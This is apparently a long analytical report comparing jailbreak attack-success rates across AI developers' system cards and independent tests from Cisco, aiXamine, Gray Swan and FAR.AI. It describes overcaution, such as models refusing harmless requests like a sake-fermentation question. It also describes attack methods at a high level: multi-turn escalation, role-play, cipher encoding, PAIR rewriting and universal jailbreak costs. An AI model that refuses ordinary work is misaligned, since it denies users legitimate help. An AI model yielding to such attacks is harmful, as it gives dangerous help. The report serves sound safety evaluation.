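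OpenAI plots this rate against the attacker's budget, which is more informative than a single number without the budget. It acknowledges that the grader's mistakes matter more at high budgets, so the results vary more there. It called the July results "directional rather than definitive" and expected the comparisons between models to change as it improved the test. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about the same as GPT-5.5 Thinking.

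OpenAI also doesn't state the level of reasoning effort when it describes the jailbreak tests in the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra cards. Its recent models can spend more or less effort on reasoning before they answer. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI explains that it shows performance as a curve across levels of effort because a single score gives a less complete picture. Longer reasoning might help a model notice an attack, or might help it produce a better harmful answer, so a reader can't guess whether more effort would raise or lower the attack success rate.

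### Which GPT-5.6 Sol?

A single model name can also refer to two versions. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI put a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT under the same name, while Codex and a product called ChatGPT Work kept the old one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for that update, distinguishes them as "July" and "August".

The September card lists the 59.0% under "GPT-5.6 Sol", without a month. OpenAI says in the card that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched. A company that used GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex therefore couldn't tell whether the 59.0% applied to the version it used.

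On 22 September, OpenAI published results for two cheaper next-generation models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, whose refusal rates on the cybersecurity set were 79.8% and 87.5%. It then issued a separate card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), for an October update. Bao Yilong reported on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn that from 7 October paying ChatGPT users got GPT-6 Sol and free users got GPT-6 Luna, and that both models beat GPT-5.6 Sol at every attack budget in the multi-turn test. So someone who read about Astra's 91.5% and then opened ChatGPT was probably using a model with a different rate.

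OpenAI warns that some of Luna's scores may reflect a general tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones, so Luna's higher rate doesn't make it the safer of the two.

The October card also shows that scores for a model with the same name can change between cards. On a separate test of biology requests, the September card gives GPT-5.6 Sol a safety score of 0.943 for severe requests and 0.911 for dual-use ones, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. The October card, as Bao reports it, gives scores of 0.954 and 0.945. If these scores are shares of safe responses, the reported rate of unsafe responses to dual-use requests fell from 8.9% to 5.5%, even though OpenAI had already replaced the model. OpenAI may have tested a different version, changed the requests or changed the grader. It reasonably advises readers not to compare scores across cards for this kind of reason.

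### From the model to the service

A buyer mostly wants to know how often attacks get through the whole service. OpenAI publishes several facts about its other safeguards, but readers can't calculate that rate from them.

In July, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. This ratio alone doesn't show what share of harmful activity the new safeguards catch. It would be about half if the earlier safeguards had caught 5%, but only about 5% if they had caught 0.5%. Some of the increase could be false alarms, and OpenAI says the stricter safeguards can inconvenience ordinary users.

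OpenAI also reports how much computing its testing took. It used more than 700,000 GPU-hours (in Nvidia A100 equivalents) to search automatically for universal jailbreaks against GPT-5.6. For GPT-6 Astra, it estimates 200,000 GPU-hours for one measured part of the automated testing, excluding the attackers' computing. Because the second figure covers only part of the work, it doesn't show that OpenAI tested Astra less. Neither figure measures how often the attacks succeeded.

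The closest thing to a result for the whole service concerns ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working exploits. OpenAI tried previously reported cybersecurity jailbreaks, and variations on known attacks, against Astra with its safeguards on. None produced an exploit that met the benchmark's definition of success. That definition is a demanding and useful measure of harm because it excludes cases where the model agrees to help but writes broken code. However, new jailbreaks that OpenAI found in the same round of testing drew some help with exploit development from Astra. OpenAI doesn't give the number of attempts behind either finding.

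The missing rate, the share of attacks that get past both the model and the filter, can't be calculated from the two published rates alone. Suppose a filter misses 10% of the attacks in the cybersecurity set (an invented figure). Astra alone fails on 8.5%. If the two kinds of failure were independent, 0.085 × 0.10, or 0.85%, of attacks would get past both. But a disguise that works on the model may also work on the filter. The combined rate could be anywhere from 0%, if the filter caught every attack that succeeded against the model, to 8.5%, if it missed them all.

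OpenAI trains its biology classifiers separately from the model's own refusals so that the two are less likely to fail together. This is sensible, but a developer would have to test the combined system to know how well it worked. The two layers can behave very differently. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes outside testing in which an early variant without the biology classifiers rarely refused one set of dangerous requests, while every variant with production safeguards refused them.

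OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 also gives useful forecasts of how often the model will produce disallowed content in ordinary use. Before release, OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply to each, and used an automatic grader to look for disallowed content. OpenAI predicted that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy and that about 0.07% would contain disallowed sexual content. These small percentages are easy to mistake for attack success rates, but most ordinary users aren't attacking the model, so the forecasts are a poor guide to what happens when somebody does.

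### Anthropic, Google and xAI

Anthropic's best-known jailbreak figures cover something that OpenAI's omit, but for a much older model. In early 2025, Anthropic published a test of its "constitutional classifiers", which are input and output filters trained on examples that a language model generates from a written list of allowed and forbidden content. Anthropic sent 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts to a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 86% succeeded without the classifiers, compared with 4.4% with them.

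Only the filters change here, while the model and prompts stay the same, so this is a fairly clean measurement of how much the filters helped against those prompts. It can't show how Claude 3.5 Sonnet compares with another company's model, and it provides no direct evidence about Claude models from late 2026, which have different training and filters.

In early 2026, Anthropic emphasised a different result for its next generation of classifiers. After more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no attack had got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. This is a test for a universal jailbreak, so an attack that got full answers to only seven of the questions wouldn't count. "No universal jailbreak" therefore doesn't mean a success rate of 0%, and it isn't comparable with the earlier 4.4%, which measures a different event.

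Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. This too describes only the worst thing found, so there may be any number of less severe jailbreaks. How much the result means depends on what Anthropic counts as critical and how hard people looked. The card predates Claude Fable 5.2, so it can't be used for that model's entry.

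Google's model cards for Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 Pro give the results of automated content-safety tests as changes from an earlier model, without the starting rate. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fall of ten percentage points in policy violations was from 12% to 2% or from 60% to 50%. Even in absolute form, a general rate of policy violations isn't an attack success rate unless the test includes attempts to get round the model's refusals. These older cards can't supply an entry for Gemini 4.

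The jailbreak compliance rates in circulation for xAI's models are 0.73% for Grok 4.5 and 0.04% for Grok 4.6. They come from a copy of xAI's material on someone else's site, so they are best treated as provisional until someone matches them to xAI's own model cards.

If they are right, and the rate is a simple share of responses, xAI must have scored at least about 2,200 responses, because a rate that rounds to 0.04% is between one success in about 2,860 and one in about 2,220. With exactly one success in 2,500, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.001% to 0.22%, which is low throughout and below Grok 4.5's 0.73%. But the rate alone can't show whether the model is robust or the attacks were weak.

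### The attempted table

This table is as close to one entry per developer as those figures allow. Anthropic has two columns because its rate and its latest severity statement concern different models. An empty cell doesn't mean that the developer ran no test or published no result.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic, classifier test | Anthropic, later card | Google | xAI (from a mirror) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
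| Model | GPT-6 Astra | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Gemini 4 | Grok 4.6 |
| Date | September 2026 | Early 2025 | September 2026 | | |
| Measure | Attacks not refused | Successful jailbreaks | Worst jailbreak found | | Jailbreak compliance |
| Result | 8.5% | 4.4% | No evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak | | 0.04% |
| Test set | Cybersecurity prompts written to beat earlier GPT models | Artificially generated jailbreak prompts | | | |
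| Tries per goal | | | | | |
| Judge | | | | | |
| Reasoning effort | | | | | |
| Filters | Off | On | | | |
| Sample size | About 350–400, estimated from the intervals | 10,000 | | | |
| Comparison offered | GPT-5.6 Sol: 41.0% | Same model without classifiers: 86% | | | Grok 4.5: 0.73% |

The three percentages in the table, 8.5%, 4.4% and 0.04%, don't support ranking Grok far ahead of the other models. OpenAI measured a model with its filters off, while Anthropic measured one with its filters on.

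Switching the filters on for OpenAI's test wouldn't fix the comparison, because the prompts would still be different. OpenAI's own results for a single model show how much the prompts matter. GPT-5.6 Sol has a safety score of 0.943 on OpenAI's ordinary test of severe biology requests, which includes material from real users and red-teamers, but it refused 10.3% of the severe biology prompts that attacker models wrote. OpenAI published both figures in the same card, and both can be right, but either one alone would make the model seem very safe or almost without safeguards, depending on which was published.

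The comparisons in the bottom row don't provide a common scale either. Relative to each baseline, successful attacks fell by a factor of about 5 for Astra, about 20 for Anthropic's classifiers and about 18 for Grok 4.6. But the first factor comes from comparing two models on prompts aimed at the older one, the second from comparing one model with and without filters, and the third from comparing two Grok versions on attacks that the mirrored figures don't identify. A developer can also report a large improvement more easily if its last model was very weak.

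The GPT-6 Astra card also contains a second, unrelated 8.5%, which is easy to confuse with the first. This one is for indirect prompt injection, and the comparison figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is 27.0%. It measures the share of scenarios in which at least one of 15 attempts worked, and Astra was tested with safeguards enabled.

### Reasons for withholding detail

The safeguards section of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card is a public summary of an internal report, and OpenAI says it left out details that might help attackers. The company also shares the scenarios it uses to think through biological attacks only with some trusted outside reviewers. Each scenario involves a particular pathogen and a particular kind of attacker.

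OpenAI's own experience is good evidence for this reason. Its red-teamers could read the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) and the internal policies that the safeguards enforce. OpenAI says this made jailbreaks easier to find than from the model's answers alone. Publishing the policies would presumably give real attackers some of the same advantage, and publishing working prompts would give them more.

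The argument is much weaker for most of the empty cells. It is hard to see how an attacker would benefit from learning that a test used 360 prompts, one try at each and medium reasoning effort, or that the judge had a false positive rate of 3%. OpenAI already publishes a table of rates by category, which could help attackers a little by showing that Astra is weaker on cybersecurity than on severe biology. Stating the number of prompts as well would reveal little more.

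Tests also become less useful as models approach perfect scores. OpenAI's cards say it had to filter StrongReject for this reason and retired two prompt-injection tests from the GPT-6 card. On one of those, scores rose from 0.649 for GPT-5.1 Thinking to 0.971 for GPT-5.2 Thinking and 1.000 for GPT-5.5. Publishing the jailbreak prompts would speed this up, since other developers might train on them, deliberately or by collecting them from the web.

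That is a good reason to keep the prompts private, but privacy doesn't stop the company that owns a test from training on it. In the GPT-5.2 card, OpenAI acknowledged that its two prompt-injection tests came from the same data it had used for training, and so didn't show how the model would handle new attacks. The half-and-half design of the Astra jailbreak set is better because it includes an unfamiliar attacker. Publishing a separate rate for each half would make the set more useful without revealing any prompts.

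The remaining reason is that these tests exist mainly to help the developer build its next model. OpenAI says that it includes scores for earlier models to show relative performance, and that its policies, graders and datasets keep changing. This makes sense for engineering, because attacks that beat the last model are a good way to check whether the new one has fixed the problem, and it is good practice to replace them once the model reliably resists them. Comparison with an earlier model can also reveal problems, such as the regressions OpenAI found in GPT-6.2.

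OpenAI's jailbreak table includes only OpenAI models, so it is little help to a buyer choosing between GPT-6 Astra and a Claude model. Adding Claude to the table wouldn't make the comparison fair, because the attackers wrote their prompts to beat GPT models, and Claude might refuse most of them for that reason alone. A fair test would need attackers to put equal effort into both, and a developer has little reason to spend that effort on a competitor's product.

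## Two independent comparisons from 2026: Cisco and aiXamine

A buyer comparing Claude with Gemini needs someone outside both companies to attack the two models in the same way. Outsiders have published tables of such results since at least 2024.

### Earlier tables that named commercial models

HarmBench, which supplied the harmful requests for several experiments described earlier, also includes results for commercial and open models. According to *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), the benchmark covers 510 harmful behaviours and 33 models, and all its attacks are single-turn. It came out in early 2024, so its commercial models only go up to roughly the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 2.

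Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard has since run HarmBench on newer models as one of its five tests. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists the November 2025 scores, on a scale where 1 is safest. The HarmBench scores were 0.98 for GPT-5, 0.92 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.65 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.40 for Grok 4. Grok 4 still averaged 0.84 over all five tests because it did well on the tests of social bias and needless refusals.

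MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, launched its AILuminate safety benchmark in December 2024 with more than 24,000 prompts in twelve hazard categories (insideHPC, *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark*, 2024). MLCommons publishes a safety grade for each named system, but the grades are for ordinary harmful requests without jailbreaks.

MLCommons has a separate jailbreak test that scores each system twice with the same judge, once on ordinary requests and once on attacks such as role-play and encoding. It calls the difference between the two scores the "resilience gap". MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* reports that the average safety score of 39 text systems fell by 19.81 percentage points under attack. All but four systems got a lower grade, and six fell by two grades.

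MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* replaces the systems' names with labels from "De-Identified System 1" to "De-Identified System 39", so a buyer can learn that jailbreaks work on most systems but not which systems resist them best. MLCommons planned public leaderboards for version 1.0, due in early 2026, but in June its website still described the jailbreak test as a draft of version 0.5.

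### Cisco's test of 15 closed models

Nicholas Conley and Amy Chang work on AI threats at Cisco. In May 2026 they published results for 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, counting Grok 4.1 Fast twice because they tested it with reasoning on and off.

In the single-turn test, each model received 2,006 adversarial prompts, and the result was the share that succeeded. In the multi-turn test, the attacker adapted to the model's replies, using strategies such as adopting a persona, rewording a refused request or escalating gradually. That test had 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, or about 466 attacks and 97 conversations per model.

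These are the results for nine of the 15. The single-turn rates for the three Nova models follow from the multi-turn rates and the differences that Conley and Chang report.

| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
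| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |

The models rank very differently in the single-turn and multi-turn tests. Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning had single-turn attack success rates a tenth of a point apart, but in the multi-turn test Nova 2 Lite had the lowest rate of all 15 models and Grok the highest. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 also had similar single-turn rates, but multi-turn attacks succeeded more than twice as often on GPT-5.4 as on Claude Opus 4.5.

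The other Claude models were close to Opus 4.5. All five had single-turn rates between 2.19% and 3.64% and multi-turn rates between 11.16% and 16.20%, and the newer Opus 4.6 had the highest multi-turn rate. OpenAI's smaller models had lower multi-turn rates than its flagship, at 12.18% for GPT-5.4 Mini and 12.61% for GPT-5.4 Nano. Many of these lower rates are too close together to rank with confidence.

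Success rates depended much more on the model than on the attacker's strategy. Averaged over all models, they ranged from 20.04% for gradual escalation to 29.89% for role-play. Within each strategy, the most and least vulnerable models were about 80 to 89 percentage points apart.

### Is it the length of the conversation?

Conley and Chang conclude that a single-turn rate is a poor guide to how well a model resists attacks in conversation. Their results support this but don't show that longer conversations caused the differences.

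The results for Amazon's models are the clearest reason for doubt. If both tests had used the same goals and scoring, extra messages could only have helped the attacker, who could open with the single-turn prompt and continue only if it failed. Yet all three Nova models had far lower attack success rates in the multi-turn test, so the tests must have differed in something besides the number of messages.

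The difference between the single-turn and multi-turn results may come from the harmful requests used. Success rates were highest for hate speech, profanity and "specialized advice" in the single-turn test, and for categories such as murder and "forest-exploitation" in the multi-turn test. Conley and Chang tested every model in both ways, but they don't say that the two tests used the same requests. If the requests differed, a model that readily produces profanity but won't discuss murder would look worse in the single-turn test for that reason alone.

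The attacks may also have been the cause. The single-turn prompts used templates, the most successful of which Cisco calls "Imposter AI". The Nova models may have been weak against templates that the multi-turn attacker didn't use.

The multi-turn percentages are also shares of attacks rather than of conversations. Claude Opus 4.5's 11.16% matches 52 successes in 466 attacks. With about 4.8 attacks per conversation, those successes could all fall in 11 of its roughly 97 conversations or be spread over 52 of them. The share with at least one success could therefore be anywhere from about 11% to 54%. A company worried about one persistent attacker would probably want that figure, but Cisco's report doesn't include it.

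### Reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast

With reasoning turned on, the success rate of multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast fell from 88.30% to 43.47%, and the single-turn rate fell from 34.15% to 23.98%.

This comparison is much better controlled than the one between single-turn and multi-turn attacks, because Conley and Chang used the same test on what they describe as the same model. In conversations, Grok was more vulnerable than Gemini 3 Pro when Grok's reasoning was off, and much less vulnerable when it was on. A table with one row for "Grok 4.1 Fast" could therefore rank it above or below Gemini, depending on the setting, even if all the measurements were correct.

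Outsiders can't check whether xAI changes anything else, such as a filter or the system prompt, when a customer switches reasoning on. Conley and Chang made this comparison for only one model, so reasoning may not halve the success rate on Claude or GPT. The result still gives buyers a good reason to ask which mode a product uses, since an app's developer might turn reasoning off to make answers faster and cheaper without users knowing.

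### How far to trust Cisco's numbers

Conley and Chang say Cisco's team balanced broad coverage with prompts that had high success rates, and they warn against reading the results as estimates of real-world frequency. Choosing prompts partly for their past success makes the rates higher than a random sample of attacks would. It could also affect the ranking, as with the prompts that OpenAI wrote to beat its older models, but Conley and Chang don't name the models on which Cisco's prompts had succeeded.

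Cisco also didn't recheck the labels in its existing data, which recorded each attack as a success or failure. Its report gives neither the mix of human and automatic judging nor any measure of how often judges agreed. Since a judge's error rates can differ between models, the smaller gaps in the table may not be real. The large gaps are much harder to explain this way. Labelling errors alone could produce the 62-point gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 only if judges had treated the two models' answers in drastically different ways.

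Conley and Chang describe their results as the behaviour of base models, without the system prompts, content filters or custom software that a product might add. But any filters that the developers' services applied by default would also have affected Cisco's test. The report doesn't give the access channel, test dates or exact version numbers, so readers can't tell which filters, if any, were active.

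Cisco sells AI Defense, a product that includes tests of companies' AI models, and in its report it advises buyers to demand multi-turn results from vendors or commission independent tests. It therefore benefits if customers believe that every model is vulnerable and that the usual benchmarks miss this. This is a reason to be careful with the report's general tone and its choice of difficult prompts, but it gives Cisco no obvious motive to favour Anthropic over Google.

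Cisco also says in a blog post that the gap between the two tests tended to be wider for models from labs that publicly emphasise capabilities than for models from labs that publicly emphasise safety. I would put little weight on this, because the study covers only five developers and sorting them by the tone of their public statements is subjective.

### What aiXamine measures

Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) ran 46 tests on 121 open and closed language models using *aiXamine*, a testing platform built at the Qatar Computing Research Institute. They group the tests into nine scores, including hallucination, privacy, code security and jailbreak robustness, and average these into an overall score. Higher scores are better throughout.

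One of the nine is called Adversarial Robustness. Among the models tested through an API, Gemini 3 has the highest score, at 77.15, followed by GPT-5 and Grok 4, while Claude 4.5 has the lowest, at 61.63. The score measures accuracy on ordinary language tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, after someone has altered the wording to confuse the model. A wrong answer on these tasks doesn't help anyone do harm, so the score has little to do with jailbreaks and doesn't contradict Cisco's results, though it may appear to.

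The jailbreak score averages three tests, which use harmful requests from AdvBench:

- Jailbroken applies fixed prompt techniques, such as manipulative instructions and role-play.
- Cipher hides the request in a code.
- PAIR is the prompt-rewriting attack that Maple and colleagues also used.

The table below gives both scores and the attack success rate for PAIR, which is 100% minus the model's PAIR score. The paper's row names are misleading because most refer to smaller or faster versions, so the table also gives the version that Deniz and colleagues list in an appendix.

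| Name in the paper | Version tested | Adversarial Robustness | Jailbreak Robustness | PAIR success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 61.63 | 98.46 | 4% |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini | 71.60 | 90.21 | 25% |
| Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.1 Fast | 68.26 | 78.07 | 62% |
| Grok 4 | Grok 4 Fast | 70.34 | 73.17 | 77% |
| Claude-3.5 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 62.67 | 70.54 | 59% |
| Gemini 3 | Gemini 3 Flash preview | 77.15 | 70.35 | 80% |
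| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 67.18 | 51.79 | 89% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 62.59 | 51.35 | 95% |
| Grok 3 | Grok 3 mini | 66.26 | 47.36 | 100% |

Claude 4.5 ranks last on Adversarial Robustness but first on Jailbreak Robustness. Gemini 3 ranks first on Adversarial Robustness but behind Claude, GPT-5 and both Grok 4 models on Jailbreak Robustness.

Averaging the three jailbreak tests makes it hard to see how badly some models did on PAIR. PAIR succeeded against Gemini 3 80% of the time, but the model's average is still 70 because it scored about 95 on Jailbroken and 96 on Cipher. The overall score makes the PAIR result even harder to see because it also covers things like hallucination and answering harmless requests. Gemini 3 did well on those, so it ranks second of 121 models, narrowly ahead of Claude 4.5.

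Newer models did much better than older ones from the same developer. PAIR's success rate was 95% on GPT-4o and 25% on GPT-5 mini, and 59% on Claude 3.5 Haiku and 4% on Claude Haiku 4.5. But AdvBench has been public since 2023, so developers have had plenty of time to train against it. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B, an open model small enough to run on a laptop, scored 98.57 on Jailbreak Robustness, slightly above Claude. That score may reflect real robustness or a learned ability to recognise this kind of test.

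Deniz and colleagues also found that models with better jailbreak scores tended to refuse more harmless requests, although the correlation was moderate (−0.39). Claude 4.5 scored 82.34 for handling harmless requests, compared with 94.43 for Gemini 3. Some of Claude's advantage may therefore come from general caution. Cisco's report doesn't measure how models handle harmless requests, so readers can't check whether the same is true of its results.

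GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was the judge for the jailbreak tests. Deniz and colleagues rescored the whole set of tests with a Google model, Gemma 3 27B, and the two judges' scores had a correlation of 0.985. This shows that the two sets of scores broadly rose and fell together. It doesn't show that either set matched human judgments, and the correlation would be just as high if one judge had given every score ten points lower.

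### Do the two studies disagree?

On jailbreaks, the two studies mostly agree. Claude models do well in both, OpenAI's models do fairly well, and Gemini and Grok do much worse against attackers that adapt. The percentages are very different, but so is almost everything about the tests:

| | Cisco | aiXamine |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Cisco's own prompts, chosen partly for high success rates | AdvBench, a public collection |
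| Adaptive attack | Conversations using five main strategies | PAIR |
| Judge | Existing labels; method not described | GPT-oss-120B |
| Access | API; channel not stated | OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to developers |
| Filters | Described as base-model behaviour | Providers' filters left on |
| Date | Published May 2026; test dates not stated | Closed models last tested in November and December 2025 |

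Deniz and colleagues say they tested systems as deployed, while Conley and Chang say they tested base models. Both reached closed models through APIs, so the difference in how they describe the filters may matter less than it seems. Neither study shows what would happen in the ChatGPT or Claude app.

Only two models appear in both studies. Cisco's multi-turn attacks had a success rate of 13.53% against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 43.47% or 88.30% against Grok 4.1 Fast, depending on the reasoning setting. In aiXamine's test, PAIR had a success rate of 4% against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 62% against Grok 4.1 Fast. Both studies found Claude Haiku 4.5 much harder to jailbreak despite using different goals, attacks and judges, so together they support that one ranking better than either does alone.

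The 62% rate that Deniz and colleagues report lies between Cisco's two figures for Grok, but little can be concluded from that. They don't say whether reasoning was on, and a different set of requests could easily have moved their rate above or below both figures.

The two studies' results seem to conflict on small OpenAI models. In Cisco's multi-turn test, GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 had similar attack success rates, at 12.18% and 13.53%. In aiXamine's test, PAIR succeeded about six times as often on GPT-5 mini as on Claude Haiku 4.5. OpenAI may have made its small models more robust between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, or PAIR may exploit a weakness in OpenAI's models that Cisco's conversations didn't. Neither study tested the other's small OpenAI model, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

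The order of Gemini and Grok is uncertain for similar reasons. PAIR succeeded more often on Gemini 3 Flash than on Grok 4.1 Fast. Cisco tested the larger Gemini 3 Pro and found that attacks succeeded on it more often than on Grok with reasoning on, but less often than on Grok with reasoning off.

The PAIR results suggest that some of the success Cisco attributes to multi-turn conversations comes from an attacker's ability to adapt and try again. PAIR uses a model's replies to revise its prompts, but it normally sends each new prompt as a fresh request, so the target never sees a long conversation. It still succeeded far more often than the fixed attacks on most of the closed models. Neither study separates the effects of adapting, having more tries and having a longer conversation. Deniz and colleagues don't report how many rewrites PAIR could make, and Conley and Chang don't report a limit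 on turns.

A fairly small experiment could settle much of this by running both sets of attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 and on Grok 4.1 Fast in each mode, with the same goals, number of tries and judge. Deniz and colleagues have released their datasets and scoring scripts, so outsiders could reproduce aiXamine's half, but they would need Cisco's prompts for the other half.

### Newer models

OpenAI and Google have released newer flagships since these tests, and a few public tables already cover them. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index of 56 models on 1 December. One of its five components tests whether models still refuse under common attacks. The headline score also rewards models for answering harmless requests, so it can't be converted into an attack success rate.

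Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from a security company that also runs jailbreaking contests, comes closer to what a buyer would want. It gives the chance that a single attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons, for 54 named models:

| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These rates combine single-turn and multi-turn attacks and cover only two kinds of harm, so they can't directly replace Cisco's figures for the older models. They are also measured per attempt, which can understate a persistent attacker's chance of success. In Gray Swan's November contest, only 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts succeeded, but 1,179 of the 4,508 participants (26%) broke a model at least once.

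*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, ranks four flagship models by yet another measure, how much it costs to break them.

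## FAR.AI's test of four flagship models under the same conditions

In July 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same attacks on flagship models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. It used the same harmful requests and the same judge for every model, which removes most of the differences that make system cards hard to compare. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and reports a count of reusable attacks and an estimate of what it costs to find one, rather than attack success rates.

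### From 1,500 attacks to a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI used 360 attacker goals, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are technical requests for information that has little legitimate use, however innocently phrased, and two outside experts rated each one. The other half openly state a harmful purpose, and no outside expert reviewed them.

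FAR.AI sent each model 360 harmful requests, ten times each and without any jailbreak. It counted a model as helping with a request if any of the ten answers gave harmful help. Claude Fable 5 helped with none of the requests, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro with one each, and Grok 4.5 with 15.

FAR.AI built the attacks from 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, that can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program randomly generated 1,000 combinations. One experienced red-teamer composed another 500, using techniques that tend to work in practice but without tuning them to any particular model. Some attacks include a scripted follow-up message, but none adapts to the model's answers.

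Running 1,500 attacks on 360 goals and four models would take more than two million conversations, so FAR.AI tested them in three rounds. It ran the rounds separately for each model and domain:

| Round | Goals in the domain | Successes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 (50%) |
| 2 | 24 others | 12 (50%) |
| 3 | All 72 | 54 (75%) |

FAR.AI calls an attack that passes the third round a universal jailbreak for that model and domain. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, scored each answer on whether it gave usable help, whether it addressed the attacker's goal, and how much of a prepared list of harmful details it contained. An answer had to pass all three checks.

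The conditions weren't identical. Gemini and Grok ran at their highest reasoning level throughout, while Claude and GPT ran at medium in the first round. Timm and colleagues say more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so this should have helped Gemini and Grok. FAR.AI also tested Gemini about two weeks before the other three.

It reached all four through their developers' APIs, so the results include whatever filters those services applied. They don't cover the consumer apps.

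### The results

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

These totals count an attack once if it was universal in at least one domain. The gap between Grok and Gemini on random attacks is too large to be chance, since the 95% confidence intervals are about 5.0% to 8.0% for Grok and 1.1% to 2.8% for Gemini.

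The expert's attacks were far more successful than random search, but they generally worked best on the same models and domains. Timm and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.93 between the two sets of success rates across the ten combinations of domain with Grok or Gemini. The expert seems to have exploited the weaknesses that random search had found rather than discovered new ones.

FAR.AI also ran the test on some older models. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had no universal jailbreaks either. Grok 4.3 had ten in biology among the expert attacks and Grok 4.5 had none, but Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3 in the other four domains.

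No attack was universal in biology on any of the four flagship models. One likely reason is that all four services blocked at least 80% of the plain biology requests before the model started to answer. Outside biology, Google's service blocked almost nothing at this stage, and xAI's blocked little except some chemical requests.

In an interview summarised in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, said biology is better protected partly because developers started there, their voluntary commitments focused on it, and safeguards take about a year to get ready for production. He also said dangerous work is easier to separate from legitimate work in biology than in chemistry. If he is right, Google and xAI already know how to build stronger safeguards but haven't yet extended them to the other domains.

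Filters that block requests in advance only partly explain the results. OpenAI's filters blocked under 3% of the plain chemical requests, yet no attack on GPT-5.6 Sol was universal in chemistry. The model's own refusals, or checks on its answers, must have stopped the attacks.

Anthropic's service blocked every plain request in all five domains. A filter that strict may also block legitimate questions. Gleave said he asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented and was moved to an older Claude model because it treated the question as biology. FAR.AI's test contains no harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would tie for first place.

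### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI published the results alongside a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets the standard if attackers cannot reliably get working help in the five domains using any known or easily found combination of the listed techniques. The standard requires only defences that developers have described publicly and that some already use, such as independent input and output filters and monitoring of the model's reasoning.

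Failing the standard is much more informative than passing it. FAR.AI has hundreds of working attacks on Grok and Gemini, and it shared the unredacted evidence with the companies so they could check it. A pass only means one set of attacks didn't work, and Timm and colleagues say that meeting the standard doesn't make a model secure.

### Why breaking Grok costs $24 or $206

FAR.AI's simplest cost measure is the amount it spent testing a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. By this measure, a universal jailbreak costs $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Multiplying these figures by the number of jailbreaks found gives a total of roughly $3,700 for the random attacks on Grok and $5,000 for those on Gemini.

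Grok's figure for the cyber domain alone is $24. It can be lower than $58 because an attack that works in three domains counts once in each domain but only once in the overall total.

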